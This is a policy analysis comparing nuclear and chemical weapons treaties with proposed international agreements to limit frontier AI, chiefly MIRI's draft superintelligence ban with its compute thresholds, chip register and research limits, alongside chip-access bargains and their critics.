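Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, wanted the Security Council to agree before the next crisis on how it would respond to a state's withdrawal from the NPT. He proposed that if a state withdrew after breaking its safeguards agreement, inspections of its existing nuclear material and equipment would continue under the Council's authority. The Council took a partial step in resolution 1887 of September 2009, which affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing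 and encouraged exporters to reserve a right to take back what they had supplied.

Changing Article X itself is close to impossible. An amendment needs the support of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board, and even then it binds only the states that ratify it. Defenders of the clause also point out that negotiators made it permissive to attract members, because some governments would not have agreed to give up nuclear weapons without a right to withdraw.

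Goldschmidt's proposal is the more useful of the two because it would keep inspectors in place, while returning equipment would do little about home-built plants or what engineers have learned. But any permanent member of the Security Council could still veto enforcement when a state left. An AI treaty with a similar exit clause would have the same problem, since a government could build up its data centres as a member and keep them when it left.

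### Did permission or politics fail?

Critics of the peaceful-use right say it creates threshold states, countries that have no bomb but could make one quickly. Sokolski objects that the usual reading of the NPT protects a right to get "to the very brink" of making bombs. In 2004 President George W. Bush complained of a loophole that let governments use civilian programmes to acquire nearly everything needed for a weapon.

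Iran is the better example for this argument. Its engineers enriched uranium to 60 per cent in declared plants, and inspectors measured the stock as it grew. But Iran's centrifuge technology began with designs from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, not with the peaceful trade that Article IV encourages. Iran's claim that it had a right to enrich mattered more after 2002, when it gave the country a respectable reason to continue. North Korea fits the argument less well because it started building its reactor before it joined the treaty and might well have finished it without joining. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have all enriched uranium without building bombs.

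Defenders of the treaty say that inspection gave plenty of warning and that governments wasted it. North Korea tested its first bomb 14 years after inspectors noticed that its account of its plutonium was wrong. Inspectors confirmed Iran's secret work in 2003, 22 years before the first strikes. In both cases governments used part of that time to negotiate limits that inspectors could check. The United States abandoned the Iranian deal while Iran was keeping to it. Blame for the collapse of the North Korean agreement is more evenly shared, because North Korea was secretly pursuing enrichment and the promised reactors were years late.

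The defenders give inspectors too much credit for uncovering Iran's enrichment plants. An exile group revealed Natanz, and Western intelligence agencies revealed Fordow. Iran announced the newest plant, at Isfahan, and no inspector has seen it.

Still, the histories support the defenders on the main point. Other governments knew for years that something was wrong, and neither country surprised the world with a bomb from work that everyone had thought innocent. But the critics are right that a country can keep getting closer to a bomb if other governments don't act on what they know. Under the NPT alone, Iran could shorten its breakout time from a year to about a week in small steps, none of which forced other governments to respond.

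The 2015 deal addressed both problems while it lasted, because its caps gave other governments time and its inspections let them check whether Iran was complying. But the caps were in a separate political agreement that had expiry dates and that one president could leave. Negotiators of an AI ban who want a year's warning would do better to put the limits that provide it in the treaty itself.

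## A draft AI agreement with a banned, a monitored and a free band

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) puts numerical limits into the main text of a draft AI agreement. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that anyone who builds artificial superintelligence (ASI) with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards ASI, for decades if necessary, while people went on using existing AI. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this. MIRI's *Summary*, a much shorter version, followed in May 2026.

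### What the draft bans

Article I bans every party from developing or deploying ASI "by any means", without exception. Article II defines ASI as an AI so much better than humans at thinking that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The introduction uses the more familiar definition, which requires superiority at all cognitive tasks. A system that far surpassed humans at biology and hacking but not at poetry might meet the first definition without meeting the second.

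Inspectors could hardly apply the agreement's definition of ASI, because nobody can safely test whether a machine is able to destroy humanity. Under Article II, the coalition therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI. A company that only wanted a better translation program could not defend itself by proving that this was its purpose.

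The presumption avoids the main weakness of a purpose rule like the CWC's, which is that it would excuse a well-meaning laboratory. Nuclear safeguards take a similar approach to plutonium that a state cannot account for.

### The three bands

Article IV sorts training runs by total operations. The table's examples estimate this total using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

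| Training compute | Rule for a new model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | free, with no report or approval | 1 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens (6 × 10^21) |
| Between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) | advance report, approval and monitoring | 8 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens (about 10^23) |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | banned, unless the coalition grants an exception | 70 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens (6.3 × 10^24) |

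The draft separately bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including for models that existed before the agreement. Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after its initial general training. By mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above the Strict Threshold, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall those weights but, according to the paper, can stop people from making large modifications to them.

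The old models would therefore stay in use, although nobody could normally train a new one on the same scale. Companies that had finished theirs in time could keep selling them, and newcomers could not catch up. The NPT similarly limits nuclear-weapon status to states that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* treats limits on what an AI can do as preferable to limits on how much computation goes into it. But developers only learn a model's abilities by training it, and they can estimate the computation beforehand. The Strict Threshold is a little below the compute of some near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run of that size would cost around a million dollars. The lower threshold is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by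 mistake.

Nobody knows how much compute an ASI would need. MIRI calls the Strict Threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. It also gambles on the free band, where someone could test methods from illegal research without a monitor noticing. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right response is to brake hard. That is a good argument for a low limit, but not for choosing 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25, and MIRI says negotiators should revisit the figure.

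### What a developer in the monitored band must do

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to train the table's 8-billion-weight model. Brazil's government must first report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's counterpart to the OPCW's staff. The report includes all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. Officials may examine the data only under supervision, and a log records what they look at. If the company does not give them enough access, they can refuse the run.

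American and Chinese inspectors then come to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains. Both sides must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors may not take away data or storage devices.

Once training begins, the company may make small changes that the technical body has approved in advance, but must report them. The technical body may monitor the run and ask for copies of the model at any stage, including the finished version. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause to the run, or to a whole class of similar runs, until it considers them safe to resume.

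These rules go well beyond the two older treaties. OPCW inspectors visit a dye works to check what it has declared, but the owner does not need their signature before each batch. The draft also sets no deadline for the inspectors' decision, so either country could hold up a competitor's work by being slow.

The whitelist works the opposite way from the CWC's schedules, which do not cover a new nerve agent until governments add it. Under the whitelist, a new training method is off limits above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body approves it. This default suits a field where inventions appear quickly, though it would also delay improvements that make AI safer.

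### Exceptions above the ban line

Under the draft, the technical body may grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can allow training above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or give runs in the monitored band a presumption of approval. Either the United States or China can veto a carve-out.

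A hospital group might, for example, get permission to train a model on a large collection of X-rays. Such a model could use a great deal of compute without learning to plan or write software, so an absolute limit on compute would deprive patients of its benefits without making anyone safer. But "medical technology" could also describe a model that is trained on the whole biology literature and designs its own experiments, which would be much closer to the general system that the draft agreement is meant to prevent.

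Unlike the CWC's exception for Schedule 1 chemicals, which is capped at one tonne, the carve-outs have no upper limit. An approved AI run could be ten or a thousand times over the Strict Threshold. Authorisation also removes the presumption that the developer is seeking ASI. Article I would still forbid the developer to build ASI, but inspectors would have to rely on a definition of it that they cannot test. A second, higher limit that no purpose could override would make the carve-outs safer.

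### What sixteen chips can do

Article V prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a declared facility, because people could otherwise evade the training limits by hiding large numbers of chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

The authors assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers (FP8), which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers more common in training, and that they achieve half their top speed. Sixteen of them then perform

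16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

Dividing 10^22 by this rate gives about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The Strict Threshold is a hundred times higher, so it takes 731 days. The draft's figures of about a week and two years are therefore correct on its assumptions, which are described in the draft as realistic but optimistic. If the same chips used 16-bit numbers and ran at 40 per cent of top speed, they would need 18 days and about five years.

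The authors argue that an owner of 16 hidden chips could stray into the monitored band but would find it impractical to reach the banned one. That holds for training a new model, but the limit on post-training is ten times lower, and the same chips would reach it in 73 days. Someone who downloaded a powerful old model could therefore break the post-training limit on equipment that nobody has to declare.

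Larger clusters are much faster. The last column gives the time by which the authors expect governments to have registered clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
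| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | day 1 |

The largest data centres could cross the ban line within a few hours. Monthly inspections, which the IAEA uses for separated plutonium, would be far too slow, so the draft requires continuous on-site monitoring, though it is unclear whether anyone could do this reliably. Crossing the line would give other governments a clear signal to act on. It would not by itself produce an ASI, just as Iran did not have a bomb when it first enriched uranium above 3.67 per cent.

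### The chip register

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country must find all its clusters above the 16-chip limit, bring them into declared facilities and send the technical body a register. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site or have fast connections to each other. The register lists the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Countries must update it at least every 90 days.

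The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval, and a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

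Article V's deadline of 120 days for governments to register every covered cluster looks unrealistic, since under the paper's own timetable the smallest ones are not expected to be registered until the second year. The paper describes data centres with 10,000 chips as easy to find and those with fewer than 100 as potentially quite difficult. It also estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even an honest government could file an incomplete register, and inspectors would have to distinguish its mistakes from deliberate concealment like Syria's.

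### Controlled and prohibited research

Limits on compute would weaken over time if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that better algorithms are likely to put ASI within reach of widely accessible hardware in the long run. Article VIII therefore restricts research as well, in four areas:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the compute it needs
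- ways to spread training across many sites, or to get around the compute limits
- better techniques for manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body classifies this research as controlled or prohibited. Governments must monitor controlled research and make it available for review. Nobody may carry out prohibited research or assist it, which includes funding, teaching and publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, remains free if it does not advance general abilities.

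Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, and auditors could work inside former AI laboratories. The authors think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and developing a new idea may take only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

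The draft largely leaves the technical body to decide where prohibited research begins, and its authors have conceded that they do not yet have good answers about the details. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses the draft as its framework and examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban, but it leaves open what the ban should cover. A programmer who made a medical model train twice as fast might not know whether the improvement was legal, whereas a chemist can look up whether a compound is on Schedule 1.

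### Counterparts in the two treaties

The authors follow most articles with a list of precedents, many of which come from the CWC and the NPT. They compare their numerical limits with other agreements, such as the 150-kiloton cap on American and Soviet nuclear tests, and do not mention the CWC's schedules or its one-tonne limit there. The closest matches are these:

| Part of the draft | Counterpart | Do the authors draw the parallel? |
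|---|---|---|
| Ban on ASI | NPT Article I | yes |
| Presumption that illegal training aims at ASI | safeguards against diversion "for purposes unknown" | no |
| Free band | CWC exemption for laboratories making under 100 g of an agent | no |
| Monitored band | declared Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites | no |
| Carve-outs | CWC permitted purposes; the safeguards exception for submarine fuel | no |
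| Chip register | declared chemical weapons factories and nuclear plants | yes |
| Monitoring of chips in use | IAEA safeguards | yes |
| Limits on chip exports | NPT Article III; CWC transfer rules; Nuclear Suppliers Group | yes |
| Interviews with researchers | IAEA Additional Protocol | yes |
| Challenge inspections | CWC Article IX | yes |
| Withdrawal clause | CWC Article XVI | yes |

According to the paper, a precedent shows only that governments can agree to a measure, not that it will work. For example, governments agreed to challenge inspections under the CWC, but none is publicly known to have requested one.

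The draft's limits on research depart furthest from both treaties. The CWC still lets chemists study nerve agents, and the Additional Protocol only requires governments to declare some nuclear research. The paper cites a closer precedent in American law, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. It also cites the scientists who agreed at Asilomar in 1975 not to carry out certain experiments in genetic engineering. The American rule protects one country's secrets, and the Asilomar guidelines were voluntary, so neither offers much evidence that rival powers could enforce a common ban on research.

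The governing council is also far smaller than the OPCW's or the IAEA's. It starts with two members, the United States and China, which can admit others. Both must agree on every proactive decision, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the arrangement as a "defensive military coalition", like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

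A small council can act quickly, but it cannot easily police its own members. A challenge inspection needs the consent of both China and the United States, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The CWC avoids this by keeping the accuser and the accused out of the decision. Under the draft, each power would have to rely on its own spies and satellites, and then choose between a public accusation, sanctions and force. The technical body's funding is also vulnerable because only council members pay for it, so American arrears like those now troubling the OPCW could do even more damage.

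The draft agreement allows much faster emergency changes than either treaty. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the 16-chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. For example, if a new training method made 10^23 FLOP dangerous, the Director-General could lower the threshold the same day, but either member of the council could block the change from continuing past thirty days.

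The draft also tries to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. A country must give twelve months' notice, against three under the NPT, and during that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This appears to have no real precedent. To back it up, Article XII allows any party to use sabotage or military force, as a last resort, against anyone trying to build ASI, whether or not they belong to the agreement. Such a threat might deter a small country from leaving, but would be far less believable against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

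### The version on the book's website

An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same compute limits and 16-chip rule, but its institutions look much more like the OPCW's.

| | Website version | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | conference of all parties and a council of 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | council of the United States and China, which can expand |
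| Main inspectors | staff of a new International Superintelligence Agency | the parties, above all the United States and China, with a coordinating body |
| Approval in the monitored band | automatic after 30 days without an answer, though the agency can extend the period | written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Information about declared training | confidential unless the agency finds a violation | shared with the United States and China |
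| Carve-outs | two-thirds of the council | technical body, subject to either member's veto |
| Challenge inspections | majority of the council | agreement of both members |
| Amendments | no party may object | agreement of the council alone |

The website version has no whitelist and restricts more research, including all work on forms of AI other than machine learning. The November draft restricts such work only if it would bring ASI closer or make cheating harder to detect.

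The rules on information matter most to companies. Under the website version, an international agency would see a French firm's training code and keep it confidential, much as the OPCW protects trade secrets. Under the November draft, the governments of the firm's two strongest foreign competitors would receive information about its training run. The draft acknowledges the risk of leaks but says the United States and China would insist on checking each other themselves. That is probably right, but other countries would be accepting supervision by two powers they could not outvote.

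The website version is fairer, and its majority votes would prevent a suspected country from blocking an inspection on its own. The November version gives the two countries that matter most a stronger reason to join, but it gives other countries less say than non-nuclear states have under the NPT, since those states at least have seats on the IAEA's board.

### Criticism and replies

One reader thought the 16-chip limit too strict and suggested allowing 64. At the speed he assumed, 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to perform the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used in the largest training runs at the time. The drafters replied that the limit is meant to keep people below 10^24 FLOP rather than below the frontier, and that 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed. The underlying dispute is over the 10^24 FLOP Strict Threshold, since anyone who accepts it has good reason to accept a small limit on hidden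 chips.

Other critics share the drafters' fear of superintelligence but would let AI advance further under control. They argue that stronger models could help with AI safety research, which a broad research ban would slow. One of them reported that agreements of this kind often collapsed in war games, which would make a plan that needs decades especially risky. The drafters reply that early human-level systems might be unable to solve the safety problem quickly, or might be untrustworthy. The dispute depends on how capable an AI must be to help with the hardest safety research, and whether people could still control it at that point, which nobody knows yet.

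Critics also say that the draft lacks an exit plan. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most such proposals envisage an eventual end, because broad restrictions give up benefits. The draft lasts indefinitely. Its commentary includes suggested conditions for relaxing it, such as years of success in solving AI safety problems, but the articles contain no test that would oblige the two council members to lift the limits.

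Another criticism is that no superpower would accept such terms. The paper responds that the agreement is meant for a time when leaders are already very worried about ASI and countries outside it would find it hard to get AI chips. This explains why a middle-sized country might join, but it gives the United States and China less reason to do so, because each could already make or buy chips without the other's permission. The paper also expresses little confidence in the details of its withdrawal clause.

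Some people worry that the draft is too lenient because it leaves the world's AI chips in place, so a country that broke the agreement could start a huge training run at once. The drafters estimate that if governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accepted the shorter breakout time to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of force to compensate. The NPT similarly allows enrichment plants even though they shorten the time a country would need to build a bomb.

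*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this problem grows. If the world's computing power keeps increasing during a pause, a country that secretly resumes work can reach the old frontier sooner, and its rivals have less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains sustainable for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends that to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. These figures depend on the assumptions, but growing computing power is a serious problem for an agreement that might have to last for decades. The draft partly addresses this by letting its council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year.

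The draft also lets people keep running existing models with few restrictions. The authors justified this in August 2025 by saying that the models of the time did not seem able to do much to advance the creation of ASI. They warned that if developers trained an AI that was dangerous merely to run, governments would have to control inference too. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the draft, adds that governments would then need to monitor even small clusters that could run such a model. Models have become much more capable since August 2025, so negotiators would have to reassess the authors' judgement before letting every old model stay in use.

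## AI proposals that trade restraint for access

The MIRI draft offers governments little in return for their restraint beyond protection from superintelligence and continued use of existing AI. Three other proposals come closer to the NPT's bargain. In two of them, a government that accepts controls on advanced AI gets chips or AI services. In the third, it mainly gets an assurance that its rivals face the same controls. All three supervise dangerous work rather than relying on an outright ban, so they resemble only the inspected middle tier of a tiered ban.

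### The three bargains

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, asks member countries for three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, within their own borders. Those that gained most from frontier AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Members would also work together to keep dangerous AI from non-member countries, partly by controlling chip exports and access to large data centres.

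Each frontier model would be tested for specific dangerous abilities before release. Models with none of these abilities would be subject only to national law, while common rules would determine whether and how companies could release the rest. A central organisation would write the standards, but each government would enforce them on its own companies. The organisation's experts and other members would check that enforcement, and a government that broke the rules could lose its membership and with it its supply of chips and software.

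Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes chip imports as the reward for regulating frontier AI training. An International AI Agency would check how each country regulated this training, and a Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries that passed import state-of-the-art chips. The domestic rules would tighten in stages. A company would at first only have to notify its government of a very large training run. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need permission. A registry would give each advanced chip a unique identity, and auditors would check chips at random.

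Belfield discusses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban. Belfield's threshold would rise over time so that it covered only a few of the newest systems. He also suggests that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project. His approach would let frontier development continue under supervision, whereas MIRI wants to freeze it.

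*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Auditors would examine each model above a compute threshold, its developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

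How often the institutes would use that power depends on whether auditors must prove danger or developers must prove safety. Scholefield and colleagues concede that testing is an immature science, and they quote Britain's institute, which says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A model that does badly on a test of whether it can help make a bioweapon is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than guiding a novice through the work. Most doubtful projects would continue if auditors had to prove danger. If developers had to prove safety, as some campaigners want, perhaps nobody could, and the threshold would become a ban in practice.

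| Proposal | AI leaders give | Other countries give | AI leaders get | Other countries get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | regulation of their own companies; a share of the benefits | the same regulation; help in isolating non-members | protection against rivals with laxer rules | AI services, computing capacity or cash |
| Secure Chips Agreement | certified regulation; no chip sales to uncertified countries | certified regulation; records of their chips | assurance against secret training runs | the right to import advanced chips |
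| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | audits; obedience to a pause | the same, if they cross the threshold | assurance that rivals face the same audits | the same assurance |

Some of the older proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review are closer to the CWC. Tolga Bilge's proposal would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It limits both where this training can happen and how much compute it can use, much as the CWC limits each country to one small-scale facility and one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals.

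### What the leaders could hand over

O'Keefe lists possible benefits: cheap access to finished models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for local experts, and cash. He warns that a badly chosen benefit could be destabilising, because a country might leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received, as North Korea did with its reactor.

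Suppose a country wants an AI assistant for its schools and clinics, and the leading AI countries send it 10,000 H100s. Those chips, running a model with 70 billion weights at a tenth of their top speed, could produce about 600 million thousand-token answers a day, plenty for a national service. But under the MIRI draft's assumptions, a training run on the same chips could cross the draft's ban threshold in 28 hours.

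If a country rented computing capacity in a data centre abroad, the owner could notice and stop a job that occupied thousands of chips for a day. Giving the country access to a finished model over the internet is safer still, since the user never holds the weights. Sending the weights is the worst choice, because nobody can take them back. Cash poses no direct danger, though the country could use it to buy chips from anyone willing to sell.

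Countries can receive much of AI's benefit without the danger, but the safest ways to provide it are also the easiest to cut off. A government whose clinics depend on a foreign company's model has to keep trusting both the company and the company's home government. Several countries turned down guaranteed nuclear fuel in 2004 because they wanted to keep the option of making their own, and many would probably want to keep the same option for computing.

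American advice on AI exports gives other countries some reason to suspect that the terms of access are meant to protect the American lead. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends promoting useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for frontier computing of their own. It also recommends safeguards on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to ensure that neither country overtakes the United States.

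Chips may also become less valuable as a reward. The H200, an Nvidia chip below the company's best, is the most advanced that China can buy under American licences. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese firms were ordering few H200s while China tried to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). O'Keefe accepts that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China joined.

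Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States should refuse any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. It describes the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, where the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted. The objection is strong for chip sales, because chips last for years and a government can drop a safety commitment at any time. It is weaker for rented computing, which the supplier can switch off.

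### Leaders and followers

An AI treaty could copy the NPT's division between weapon states and the rest by separating countries that had trained a model above a certain size, or that controlled the supply of chips, from all others. Chips for Peace would be fairer than the NPT in one respect. Its leading countries would have to regulate their own frontier companies, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states accept inspection only at civilian plants they choose to offer.

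O'Keefe's plan would let the leaders keep their lead. It has no counterpart to the NPT's disarmament promise and relies on shared benefits to make the inequality acceptable. He recognises that many poorer countries think the IAEA's programmes fell short of their promises, and he wants the recipients to help design the new programmes from the start.

Most countries would give up very little by promising not to build frontier AI, since they could not afford to build it anyway. The bargain matters for countries that could build or buy the capability. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that Washington sort countries into tiers for chip exports, treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland more generously, and use chips to strike deals with undecided powers. If a country's tier depends on its friendship with Washington, the country has little reason to accept inspections to move up.

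China would be the hardest country to classify as a leader or a follower. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in September 2026 that China blames a century of humiliation on having missed the industrial revolution and does not intend to miss the AI revolution (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A country that sees AI that way will not sign as a follower. The NPT avoided this problem because China had tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear-weapon state. An AI treaty would probably have to count China as a leader.

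A country that gave up nuclear weapons gained a matching promise from its neighbours, which were often the countries it feared most. With superintelligence, by contrast, the main danger to the followers comes from the leaders, who are the most likely to build it. Access to chips would not protect the followers from that danger, though audits and the power to pause would offer some protection.

### The price of abstaining

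Governments could easily give up Schedule 1 chemicals because the world had little use for them, but the most capable AI is also the most valuable. Belfield estimates that by 2030 one training run could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, on tens of millions of H100-equivalents drawing 5 gigawatts, after a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Owners who had spent that much would strongly oppose a rule that left the machines idle.

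A country that accepted a ban on superintelligence would give up only the difference in value between the best AI it could still use and the best it could otherwise have built. If nobody could control a superintelligence, the country would lose nothing worth having. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether political leaders believe the warnings that superintelligence can't be controlled. Those who think they could control it will see it as the largest prize available, and will also fear that a rival might get it first.

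*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. It finds strong precedent for only one multilateral approach to such technologies, a non-proliferation treaty combined with norms about use. Non-proliferation, however, mostly restrains countries that are behind in developing the technology.

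The CWC does not refute them. The United States and Russia gave up their chemical weapons, but both kept nuclear weapons and powerful conventional ones. Two other agreements are better candidates:

- In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to a ten-year pause in building battleships, then the strongest weapons at sea, and capped the size of new ones. They scrapped dozens of ships that they had built or begun. But they kept large fleets and shifted money into cruisers, whose number the treaty did not limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.
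- In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to develop or test missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each could keep two fixed sites, which they later cut to one. Nothing else could shoot down an incoming missile. But the defences of the time worked poorly, and both governments could rely on the threat of retaliation instead. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

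The missile treaty is the stronger counterexample because it restricted development itself and lasted thirty years, but it is not a clear one, since retaliation was arguably a substitute for defence. There have also been few technologies of this kind, so the lack of a precedent is a reason for pessimism but does not prove that a ban is impossible. Both agreements held while the parties thought a race would leave them no safer, and leaders who believed that about superintelligence might agree to a ban too.

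Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an international monopoly, in which one joint body would develop the most powerful AI. Bilge's joint laboratory is a version of this idea, which revives the 1946 plan for an authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a system of restrictions, though governments might have to give up some sovereignty. They conclude that it is too early to say which approach is most feasible.

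### The case against the nuclear framework

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against the comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in every sector, whereas the most important application of splitting the atom has been the bomb. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. The article also argues that AI can help people make weapons, but so can a doctorate in physics, which governments do not control as they control arms.

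The article's main argument is that the nuclear system is an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. Bomb-makers need plutonium or enriched uranium. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, and smugglers have already moved large numbers to China. A few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate production now, but export controls give everyone else a strong reason to catch up. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and trained models are software, which people can copy and companies want to sell widely. If freely downloadable models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the best chips will not prevent much.

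The article also argues that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so a treaty has no obvious threshold to enforce. It recommends relying on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the international organisations for aviation and telecommunications, and warns that work on an "IAEA for AI" could draw effort away from them.

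This criticism is convincing against treating all AI like uranium, but less so against a tiered ban, which would leave ordinary AI alone. The article does not consider the CWC, which already deals with an industry whose products are in every home. Most of the regulators the article recommends are also compatible with a ban on the top tier. For example, the FDA keeps new drugs off the market until it has approved them, which is stricter than what Chips for Peace would require of most models.

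The article acknowledges that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, and so have the all-or-nothing effect that it says current AI lacks. It calls this idea ambiguous and unproven, which is fair, but a ban on superintelligence is meant for the case in which the idea is right.

Exclusion depends on controlling supply, and Belfield's figures show that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Nuclear material and chips are also more alike than they seem, because both take specialised machinery to produce. Natural uranium is fairly common, but countries struggle to make a bomb because enriching it requires that machinery. A. Q. Khan's network smuggled enrichment technology to several countries,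 yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

But Belfield assumes that the best AI will keep needing ever more computing power, and he accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if it did not. The critics are probably right that chip controls will delay the spread of the technology but cannot prevent it permanently. A ban could use that delay, but it would need other means of enforcement before the delay ended.

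### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have agreed to far less than any of these proposals calls for. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

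The American text calls this the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text calls it an AI dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in mid-November there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

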